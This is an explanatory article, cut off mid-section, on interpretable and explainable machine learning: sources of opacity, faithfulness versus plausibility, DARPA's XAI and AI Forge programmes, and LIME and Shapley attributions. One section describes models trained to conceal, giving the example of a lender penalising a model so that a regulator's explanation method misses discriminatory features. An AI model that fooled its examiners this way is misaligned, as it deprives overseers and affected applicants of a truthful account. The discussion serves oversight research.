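# Interpretable and explainable machine learning, and the limits of explaining models that were not designed to be understood

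## What it means for a model to be opaque, interpretable or explained

Interpretable machine learning and explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) are overlapping fields of research on making predictive computer models understandable to people. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk of dying, and courts in the United States to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many of these models reach their outputs in ways that people, including the engineers who built them, cannot follow. Some researchers develop separate methods to describe what a finished model does, while others build models simple enough for people to follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces the field back to at least the early 1990s, and *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*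 (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) reports more than 20,000 publications on the subject from the preceding five years.

### What a trained model is

In this literature, a model is a function that takes a list of numbers describing a case and outputs a prediction. Practitioners call the input numbers features, and examples include a defendant's age or number of earlier offences. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write the function as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the function that are set during training and fixed afterwards. On their account, Newton's law of gravity is a model in the same sense as a neural network, but with far fewer parameters.

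To train a model, developers collect $n$ past cases with known answers $y_i$ and let a program adjust $\theta$ until the average error is as small as it can make it:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how far a prediction lies from the right answer. No term in the sum depends on whether a person could follow the calculation, or on whether the model would still be right if somebody acted on its predictions. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a case where this mattered. A model trained to predict death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Fewer of these patients did die, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their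 risk.

Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the demand for interpretability to what they call incompleteness, meaning that the formal objective leaves out something people care about and nobody knows how to add it. They see no need for explanations where the problem is well understood or mistakes have minor consequences, and give sorting letters by postal code as an example.

Some models are easy to follow all the same. Rudin prints one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found it in data from Broward County, Florida. In plain words it runs:

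1. If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first three lines do not apply to a woman of 22 with one prior offence, so the prediction is no arrest. With one more offence on her record, line 2 would apply and the prediction would change to arrest. A defence lawyer can see that sex counts only against men of 18 to 20 and that the seriousness of the current charge is not used, and can object to either. The list is short because CORELS minimises the fraction of misclassified cases plus $\lambda$ times the number of rules. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

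A neural network given the same task computes many weighted sums of the features in its first layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to each. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, until the network produces its output. A small network with 20 features, two layers of 100 units and a single output has 12,301 adjustable numbers, and one prediction takes 12,100 multiplications. Each multiplication is easy, but the intermediate results need not correspond to anything that has a name, and a change in one feature can shift all of them at once. A person who worked through the whole calculation would therefore get the right output without knowing what had decided it. Commercial systems are far larger. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes networks with billions of connections, whose developers design the rules of training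 but not the behaviours that emerge from it.

### Where opacity comes from

Complexity is only one reason a person may be unable to follow a model. In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell (2016) separates three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scores: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run.

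A model can be opaque because it is secret, because people lack the training to understand it, or because it is too complex even for specialists, and the remedy depends on the cause. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts consult in parole and bail decisions, is secret. It draws on more than 130 factors, but Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand the model if its owner published it. A published statistical formula may still be opaque to a defendant who never studied statistics, who would need education or an expert to explain it. Neither disclosure nor training is enough for a large neural network, because even a specialist with access to every weight cannot say why it classified a particular case as it did.

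The term "black box" blurs the distinction between these forms of opacity. Rudin applies it both to functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and to proprietary ones, and does not consider the reader's training. A model can also be opaque in more than one way, as when a commercial language model's weights are both secret and far too numerous to read. Most technical work on explanation addresses scale and complexity, and is of little use when a company declines to disclose its model.

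### Models never designed to be understood, and models trained to conceal

Nothing on Burrell's list involves a model that hides anything, since secrecy is something a company does with a model. If the pneumonia predictor had been a neural network, its opacity would have been a by-product, because its developers rewarded correct predictions and did not require the model to be understandable. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) describes the usual situation as a correction applied to a system "that was never designed for accountability".

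A model trained to conceal differs from one that is merely complex, because its training rewarded outputs or internal workings that mislead an examiner. Suppose a lender's decisions depend on the applicant's neighbourhood, and the lender knows which explanation method the regulator uses. The lender could add a term to the training objective that penalises the model whenever that method reveals the neighbourhood's influence, while keeping the decisions the same. The resulting model might be no larger or harder to compute than one trained without the penalty.

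The same evidence supports different conclusions about an ordinary network and a concealing one. An explanation method can fail on an ordinary network because the network's computation is too complex for it, but training has not pushed the errors towards an innocent-looking answer. The network's behaviour on a fair sample of cases is also a reasonable guide to its behaviour on similar cases. A concealing model was trained partly to defeat the examiner's tests, so a clean result is least reliable where the examiner most needs it. Success on ordinary networks is therefore little evidence that a method can detect concealment. Conversely, when researchers deliberately build a model that fools a method, they show that the method is unsafe against an adversary, but not how well it describes ordinary models.

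Concealment can be unintentional. Lipton warns that developers may, deliberately or not, optimise an algorithm to give misleading but plausible explanations. Training the part of a system that writes the explanations on whether people like them is enough to cause this.

### Interpretability and explainability

Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers published claims about interpretability without agreeing on what the word meant. A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", which became a standard definition. Because this depends on the human, the same model can be interpretable to an actuary and opaque to her client. The survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) lists other definitions alongside this one, including the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision and the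 degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's decisions. A model can be interpretable in the second sense but not the first, since someone who has used a spam filter for years may predict its decisions well without knowing what causes them.

The word "explainability" is used even less consistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some hold that explainable models are interpretable by default but not the reverse, and some use the words interchangeably. Gambhir and colleagues belong to the first group. For them, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns whether that structure maps onto existing scientific knowledge. For Rudin, an interpretable model has a constrained form that people can use directly, and an "explanation" is a second model fitted to imitate a black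 box, a use of the word that she considers misleading. A physicist may therefore take "this network is explainable" to mean that its parts correspond to known physics, while a reader of Rudin may take it to mean that a second model has been fitted to imitate it.

Most of these authors distinguish inherently interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. Designers constrain an inherently interpretable model, such as the CORELS list, before or during training so that people can follow its actual computation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Lipton's examples include a caption that a second network writes about the first one's decision, and a diagnosis backed by similar past cases ("this tumour looks like these others"). For him, the advantage of post-hoc methods is that they leave the original model and its accuracy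 unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that somebody has to verify any claim that a model is inherently interpretable. Researchers had given that label to attention mechanisms, components of language-processing networks that weight some words more heavily than others, before later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the network's reasoning.

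Explanations also differ in scope. Doshi-Velez and Kim call an understanding global if it covers general patterns, such as which features govern the formation of galaxies, and local if it covers one decision, such as why a bank rejected a particular loan. A scientist or an auditor looking for bias usually needs a global explanation, while the rejected applicant usually needs a local one. A local explanation may not hold even for very similar inputs. Lipton points out that a saliency map, which highlights the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive, can change greatly when a single pixel moves.

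### Lipton's three senses of transparency

For models that people are supposed to read directly, Lipton split "transparent" into three properties.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the prediction. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no fixed protocol for measuring simulatability. That study asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) designs for simulatability by limiting the depth of its decision trees, which route each case through a branching series of yes-or-no questions.

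A model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive meaning. In a decision tree, for example, one branching point might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150".

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Later authors use the term differently. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), it means that one can understand the procedure by which the finished model generates its output, which is a much easier condition to satisfy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but the three properties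 are independent under Lipton's definitions. For example, anyone can simulate a four-line rule list, even if it came from a haphazard search with no guarantee of returning the same list on a second run.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation that is separate from the model can be wrong about it. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an interpretation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct.

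An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's reasoning. For example, a second network can be trained on explanations written by people to explain a model's predictions in English. The training rewards sentences that resemble what a person would say but does not tie them to the calculation that produced the prediction, so the text may be fluent and sensible yet unrelated to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads such an explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who mistakes it for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least put the judge on guard.

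Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not ask people to rate faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility, or how convincing the explanation seems. Matching a model's outputs doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Suppose that height and shoe size rise together, and that a network reads only height. An imitation that reads only shoe size could match nearly all the network's predictions but misrepresent how the network makes them. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They propose measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and regions of input.

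### Four hard cases

Nobody can hold a decision tree with 5,000 nodes in mind or say what it does in general, even though textbooks call decision trees interpretable. Anyone can still trace how it reaches a single prediction. About half of its nodes are end points, so if the tree is balanced, each case passes through only eleven or twelve questions, and that path is a perfectly faithful local account. Lipton anticipated this distinction when he suggested that simulatability may come in two types, one based on the total size of a model and the other on the computation behind a single prediction. The tree is therefore interpretable to a rejected applicant who wants to know the reason for one decision, but not to an auditor who needs to understand the whole model.

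A linear model with 10,000 features is harder to understand than the reputation of linear models suggests. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need nearly 28 hours to work out one prediction. If the features are word counts and an email contains only 60 distinct words, the other products are zero and the job takes ten minutes, so the work per case again depends on more than the size of the model. Each weight gives the change in output when its feature rises by one and the others stay fixed, so its meaning depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. When features outnumber training cases, a unique solution is not guaranteed unless the objective includes a penalty that selects one. Lipton concludes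 that a compact neural network could be more transparent than such a model.

The third case is a simple formula: add 0.6 times score A to 0.4 times score B, and approve the loan if the total exceeds 0.5. Anyone who can do basic arithmetic can simulate it. But if score A comes from a neural network and score B from a credit bureau that keeps its method private, they still learn nothing about why the bank refused the loan. The formula does not meet Lipton's criterion of decomposability, because its inputs have no intuitive meaning. In the terms of Gambhir and colleagues, it has a clear structure that nobody can connect to knowledge about borrowers. The system seems interpretable only if "the model" means the last step alone. If the model includes everything between the applicant's file and the decision, it is as opaque as its most opaque part.

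Lipton observes that human beings have none of his three kinds of transparency, and that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. He cites reports on college admissions in which reasons such as "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Some of the people who gave those reasons may have been lying, but an admissions officer could also sincerely believe that she rejected an applicant for lack of leadership and be mistaken. Her explanation would then be plausible but unfaithful. Questioning her further would only reveal more of what she believes. A better test is to give her pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's race and see whether her decisions change, because the result doesn't depend on whether she or anyone else believes her reasons.

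## The research programmes of DARPA and other funders

Programs that could explain their conclusions existed decades before the opaque models described above. In the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, specialists supplied rules and the program chained them by logical inference. The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University wrote to advise doctors on bacterial infections. A doctor who wanted to know why it was asking a question could type WHY, and the program printed the rule it was working on. One rule, in plain words, was that if the bacterium is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is some evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. The printout was faithful because the program reached its conclusion by applying that rule.

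The systems did not succeed, even though their traces were faithful. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), write that a summary of a program's inner workings often failed to give users the understanding they needed, and that the systems were too brittle to handle real-world complexity. Machine learning models that construct their own internal representations overtook these systems, and a trace of such a model is of little use. A trace of the small neural network in the previous section, for example, would be a list of 12,100 multiplications.

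### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015. Its staff spent a year surveying researchers and comparing possible lines of work. On 10 August 2016 the agency published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It asked for new machine-learning techniques and new ways of presenting explanations that would let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

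DARPA's programme was meant for people who use a system, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to pursue activity flagged by an algorithm whose flags are often wrong, or an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. Its purpose did not include explaining decisions to people who are subject to them but do not operate the system, such as defendants or rejected loan applicants.

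Work began in May 2017 and lasted four years. Eleven teams, seven led by universities and four by companies or research institutes, each built a system that paired a model with an interface for explaining it. Five teams worked on classifying events in video, images and text, three on autonomous systems, and three on both. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

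For the first evaluations, in autumn 2018, the laboratory gave the teams a template for experiments on people. Participants did a task with the system's help under one of four conditions: full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, or a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing full explanations with none measures the effect of the explanations. Comparing the explainable system with the standard one shows whether users do worse because the explainable model predicts less well.

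The researchers scored explanations against preset criteria of goodness and asked users how satisfied they were. They also tested whether users understood the system, performed the task better and knew when to rely on it. None of these measures compares an explanation with the model's computation. Users rated how accurate they found the explanations, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument such ratings can measure only plausibility. The test of understanding comes closest to measuring faithfulness, because it includes predicting what the system will do in new situations. A user misled by an unfaithful explanation should predict badly, at least where the explanation and the model diverge.

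### The notional graph and the three strategies

DARPA based the programme on what it called an inherent tension between predictive accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was often the most accurate technique and the least explainable, while decision trees were the reverse. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph of learning performance against explainability, which places random forests, support vector machines and various probabilistic models between neural networks and decision trees.

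They describe the graph as "notional", and it has no units on either axis. A measured version would require choosing a data set, recording each technique's error on it and scoring each model's explainability, but there was no agreed scale for doing so. The graph also gives each technique a fixed region, although a decision tree with five nodes is far easier to follow than one with 5,000. The programme's managers later described the tension as an assumption consistent with research at the time, and a later section examines whether it is real.

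If accuracy and explainability conflict, different users will want different trade-offs, so DARPA set out to fund techniques across the whole range of them. In the solicitation, it described three strategies as examples of what teams might propose.

Under deep explanation, researchers would modify neural networks to learn features people can recognise, or to produce explanations along with their predictions. DARPA listed design choices researchers could alter, including the training data, the arrangement of layers and the loss function. They could, for example, add a term $\lambda R(\theta)$ to the average error that training minimises, where $R$ is large when the network's internal features are hard to interpret and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the developers will give up to make them easier to interpret. It is hard to define an $R$ that a computer can calculate and that matches what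 people find understandable.

The interpretable models strategy replaced ordinary neural networks with techniques that learn more structured or causal models. DARPA's first example was Bayesian rule lists, which are ordered if-then rules much like the CORELS list above. Cynthia Rudin, who later wrote the best-known critique of explaining black boxes, helped invent them.

In model induction, researchers feed a finished model many inputs, record the outputs and infer a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way. The method was attractive because it does not require examining the original model's internals, so it could apply to almost any system. DARPA also suggested using reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of what a system had done. A plausible explanation need not be true of the system, and DARPA did not say that it should be.

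### Which teams changed the model

DARPA funded both the design of interpretable models and, under model induction, the analysis of models that nobody had designed to be understood. The programme's name could suggest that it funded only the second, because Rudin uses "explanation" for a second model that imitates the first. DARPA's third category, deep explanation, includes both approaches. A new loss function changes the model itself, but DARPA also counted methods for visualising an existing network's layers, and a second network that writes explanations for the first, which leave the original network unchanged.

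The table uses the descriptions in Gunning and Aha to sort nine of the eleven projects by whether the team altered the model that made the predictions.

| Team | What it set out to do | The predicting model |
|---|---|---|
| Charles River Analytics | Add and remove concepts in the input of a trained network, then fit a causal model of the effects | Unchanged |
| Rutgers | Select the training examples that best explain a model's decisions | Unchanged |
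| Texas A&M | Train simple models to mimic deep ones | Unchanged |
| UT Dallas | Learn probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees | Replaced |
| UCLA | Represent scenes and plans as graphs of parts and causes, built on neural-network features | Partly replaced |
| SRI International | Add attention components and image generators that work with recognisable parts, such as human poses | Redesigned |
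| Oregon State | Combine hand-written programs with neural networks, then explain the networks | Redesigned, then explained |
| Carnegie Mellon | Learn explainable decision policies, and separately describe black-box ones | Both approaches |
| UC Berkeley | Build networks with explicit structure, and train further networks to write post-hoc explanations | Both approaches |

The Palo Alto Research Center also changed the model, by restricting the capacity of its networks and adding a layer of human-readable symbols. Raytheon BBN is harder to classify. It matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had both. The team was labelling a finished network if the neurons already responded to those concepts, but redesigning the network if training had aligned them. On this count, three teams left the predicting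 model alone and seven altered it in at least part of their work, so DARPA funded more than the analysis of finished models.

Altering a model does not necessarily make it readable, however. Oregon State's programmers wrote agents for a strategy game as ordinary programs with gaps, called choice points, where the agent had to make a decision such as which enemy base to attack. The researchers trained a neural network to make each choice by playing the game repeatedly. Anyone reading the program can see the options, but not why the network picks one. The team therefore trained a second network to compress each decision into a few features, and asked experts to describe these because they had no obvious meaning at first. The explanation could be wrong if the second network approximates the first badly or an expert gives a feature a misleading name.

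UCLA's graphs have a similar problem to the loan formula with opaque inputs. A person can follow how the graph combines "arm", "cup" and "reaching" into "drinking", but a neural network still decides which pixels are an arm. UT Dallas came closest to building inherently interpretable models, though its researchers also planned to combine theirs with neural networks and support vector machines. The programme thus funded a good deal of redesign but few systems that a person could follow from input to output.

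### The programme's own verdict

The people who ran the programme assessed it in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), published in *Applied AI Letters*. David Gunning had created the programme, Matt Turek had managed it since 2019, and Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory had led the evaluation team. They reported disappointments as well as successes.

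DARPA had planned for the teams to test their systems on common problems in the second phase, but dropped this when the managers decided that exploring many approaches in many domains would be more valuable. Without a shared task, one team's explanations could appear better than another's because of the problem, the interface or the choice of participants. Vorm's team instead developed a scoring system for the user studies, covering their tasks, participants, hypotheses and analysis. A high score meant that a study was well designed, whatever it had found about the explanations.

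About 12,700 people took part in the studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video call. The other 10,800 or so (85 per cent) worked unsupervised, many on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A typical online worker has little in common with the analysts and operators for whom DARPA wanted explanations. Gunning and colleagues give no overall figure for how much the explanations helped. Results varied between studies, and a later section reports some of them.

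They concluded that there is no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. A doctor would explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a medical review board. They thought software that could adjust its explanations to its audience was still far off.

The psychology team planned to summarise theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model and check that model against the evaluation results. Such a model might have predicted from an explanation's properties how well it would serve a given user, so developers would not have needed an experiment for every new design. Building it proved "a bridge too far", and the team produced a descriptive model instead. In this model, an explanation changes the user's mental picture of the system, and that picture affects both performance and trust. The model helped the researchers decide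 what to measure, but developers still had to test each explanation on people.

Gunning and colleagues report evidence that training a system to explain itself can improve its performance, the finding that fits least well with the programme's starting point. They suggest that the explanations act as additional supervision. An image classifier trained to name fur and whiskers as well as output "cat" learns something about which parts of the picture matter, while one trained only on the label may rely on the sofa in the background. They caution that the effect may not appear in all cases and that much work remains to find out when it does. The evidence applies only to methods that change training, since a post-hoc method does not change the model's accuracy.

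### AI Forge

Gunning and colleagues also wrote that the idea of an AI apocalypse had faded "from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". Five years later, DARPA was asking universities how to contain AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps, on the assumption that they might not be trustworthy.

DARPA developed AI Forge, a programme of university research on AI for national security, jointly with the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collaborates closely on the programme. According to DARPA's announcement of 1 June, *AI Forge* (2026), representatives of leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped to define 15 research challenges. Five concern interpretability, five concern control (keeping systems within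 what their operators intend), and five concern resistance to deliberate attack.

In its accompanying report, *AI Forge*, DARPA says that many existing interpretability methods provide "only correlational insight", of the kind that tells an operator that a feature mattered. For example, a method might show that a signal inside a network is strong whenever the network recommends a strike. The signal might cause the recommendation, or it might merely accompany the actual cause. Researchers can find out by suppressing the signal and seeing whether the recommendation changes, and DARPA wants causal claims that can be tested in this way. It also judges that current methods do not scale, because they depend on experts analysing each model by hand.

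The five interpretability challenges in the June report were:

1. Scale up causal methods so that operators can predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour in critical settings.
2. Find the root cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals.
3. Automate the production of explanations for different users and kinds of data, and verify them continuously.
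4. Trace how an agent forms goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory.
5. Evaluate AI systems for scientific discovery when they surpass human experts.

On the automation challenge, DARPA warns that machine-generated explanations risk being "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. In 2016 it had proposed story generation as a way to produce plausible explanations. Language models have since made such stories easy to generate, and the agency now treats their plausibility as a hazard.

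AI Forge also differs from the Explainable AI programme in its approach to models. It offers university researchers access to AI companies' large models and computing power, and its interpretability challenges mostly concern diagnosing existing systems. None requires a model simple enough for a person to follow, although the question of how to make agents interpretable leaves room for redesign. Under the heading of control, DARPA does invite changes to the models themselves, for example so that they recognise when they are uncertain and ask for guidance. The description of DARPA's research as an effort to explain existing models, which was wrong about the Explainable AI programme, is therefore much nearer the truth for AI Forge's interpretability research.

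DARPA promised to revisit the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page from the company that operates the programme's online platform, lists nine challenges in the second round, down from 15. Two are in interpretability, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". The evaluation of scientific results has moved to a new research area called AI Assurance, and automated explanation and the tracing of agents no longer have their own challenges. Researchers now have to show that they can detect a failure early enough to act on it, establish its cause and work out how to correct it, so an explanation that satisfies its readers but gives no warning of a failure would not be enough.

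AI Forge's project budgets and timelines are modest. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes 12-month projects, capped at $1.5 million each in the first round, and says universities may submit one proposal per round. Riverside Research, which runs the competition, passes proposals to a governing council that chooses the winners after a day of presentations. In August 2026, *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. GovSignals' *AI Forge* later listed the first round as closed but named no winners. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a reprint of a government press release, puts AI Forge at $40 million. That would fund 26 projects at the first round's cap if none of it went to administration or computing.

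### Other public funding

The European Research Council has funded work on explaining finished models, notably a project by the Italian computer scientist Fosca Giannotti that began in 2019 and is also called XAI. In the United States, some recent public funding for more transparent systems goes to research that combines machine learning with explicit rules, which is in part a return to the methods of expert systems. DARPA's CLARA programme (Compositional Learning-and-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), which opened in 2026, funds research that combines learned models with automated logical reasoning. Such a system could show the logical steps behind a conclusion, but those steps would still depend on what the learned part supplied.

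The Department of Defense is funding a related project, SOLIR, with a five-year award of $7.5 million. Ventsias (2026) reports in *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* that Salim El Rouayheb of Rutgers leads the project with colleagues at four other universities. Rule-based systems reason explicitly but cope badly with uncertainty and missing information, while learned models have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The team hopes to develop a mathematical theory that covers both and to release software that demonstrates it. Soheil Feizi, who leads the University of Maryland's share, expects such systems to make predictions and explain how they reached them. He is studying how an AI system can identify the concepts and rules relevant to a task. MYCIN's rules were readable because doctors had supplied the concepts in them, but a system that finds its own concepts may settle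 on some that doctors have no name for.

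## Explaining a single prediction

Some of DARPA's teams kept the predictive model unchanged and used a separate method to explain it. The best-known methods of this kind explain one prediction at a time. Most are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change to the input that would have led to a different output.

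A made-up credit score is enough to compare them. Suppose a bank's model reads only income and debt. An applicant with low income and high debt scores 10. High income alone raises the score to 30, low debt alone raises it to 20, and both together raise it to 80. Let $x_1$ be 1 for high income and 0 for low, and let $x_2$ be 1 for low debt and 0 for high. This formula gives all four scores:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 10 + 20x_1 + 10x_2 + 40x_1x_2$$

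Suppose a model gives every applicant 10 points, adds 20 for high income and 10 for low debt, and adds another 40 only when an applicant has both. An applicant with both scores 80. The formula does not determine how much of the 40 points belongs to income and how much to debt, and attribution methods differ largely in how they divide them. The user of a real opaque model would not have the formula and would have to work from the model's outputs, or from the rates at which they change as the inputs change.

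### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They assumed that a model with complicated overall behaviour may still be nearly linear close to one input. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Describe the input as a list of components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
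2. Make many copies of the input with a random selection of components switched off, by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model with few components to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

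$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which components are still on. $D$ measures distance, the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made $\Omega$ infinite for any explanation with more than $K$ words, so $K$ is a hard limit on length.

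The credit score uses two features, so there are only four possible copies of the applicant and no sampling is necessary. A feature is "off" when income is low or debt is high. If each feature that is off divides a copy's weight by four (a $\sigma$ of about 0.85, with ordinary straight-line distance), the best linear fit gives 52 points to high income and 42 to low debt, with a constant of −15.6. It predicts 78.4 for the applicant, close to the model's 80. For someone with low income and high debt, it predicts −15.6, but the model gives 10. The error is large because that copy has only a sixteenth of the original's weight.

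The coefficients depend heavily on the width $\sigma$. If every copy has the same weight, they are 40 and 30. As $\sigma$ shrinks, they approach 60 and 50, the points the applicant would lose by giving up each advantage while keeping the other. Both pairs are correct fits, and nothing in the model determines which width to use.

LIME can expose a bad model when LIME's components match what the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of the test posts. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the influential words. These words have nothing to do with religion, but 99 per cent of the training posts that contained "Posting" were in the atheism class. The method fails when the components do not match what the model uses. For example, if a model labels sepia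 photographs as retro, greying out one patch at a time will not reveal this, because the colour is everywhere. A straight line may also fit the model badly even close to the input, though the user can measure the misfit on the sampled copies.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. When the rule is applied to a prediction, the features are the participants, and they share the change in the model's output from a reference case. The method starts from the reference case, switches the features one at a time to their values in the case being explained, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output.

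The credit depends on the order. With income first, the score goes from 10 to 30 to 80, so income earns 20 points and low debt earns 50. With debt first, it goes from 10 to 20 to 80, so low debt earns 10 and income earns 60. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, which gives 40 to income and 30 to debt. They sum to 70, the difference between 80 and the reference score of 10. The general formula for feature $i$ out of a set $N$ of $d$ features is

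$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For income, $S$ is either empty or contains debt alone, and each case has a weight of one half, so the sum is $\tfrac12(30-10) + \tfrac12(80-20) = 40$.

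Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable participants must receive equal shares, a participant who never changes anything must receive nothing, and if two games are added together, each participant's share must be the sum of their shares in the two games. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used a similar uniqueness result to argue that explanations should use Shapley values, and called its version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

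Lundberg and Lee also connected the rule to LIME. They described LIME's weights as heuristic choices and derived the weights that make the same regression return Shapley values:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

$M$ is the number of components and $|z'|$ is the number still on. The weight is infinite for the copies with all components on or all off, so the fitted line must pass exactly through both. In the credit example, the constant must therefore be 10 and the two coefficients must add up to 70. The copies with one advantage would by themselves give coefficients of 20 and 10. Least squares splits the remaining 40 points evenly, so the coefficients are 40 and 30. This procedure, KernelSHAP, needs only the model's outputs.

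Lundberg and Lee dropped the condition that interchangeable features be treated equally, considering it redundant. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that this leaves a gap in the uniqueness argument, because a rule that always adds features in the same order also meets the remaining conditions. In the credit example, such a rule would give income 20 and debt 50 if income always came first. Restoring the condition closes the gap, but the proof still takes $v$ as given, and users have the most freedom in choosing $v$.

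### What a "missing" feature means

The formula uses the score of an applicant whose debt figure is missing, but the bank's model cannot process an application with a blank, so someone has to decide what value to fill in.

One option is to take the missing values from a baseline, a single reference case. The calculation above used a baseline with neither advantage. Suppose the user instead chooses a baseline with high income only, which scores 30. Switching income from the baseline's value to the applicant's now changes nothing, since both are high, while switching debt raises the score from 30 to 80. The Shapley values are then 0 for income and 50 for debt.

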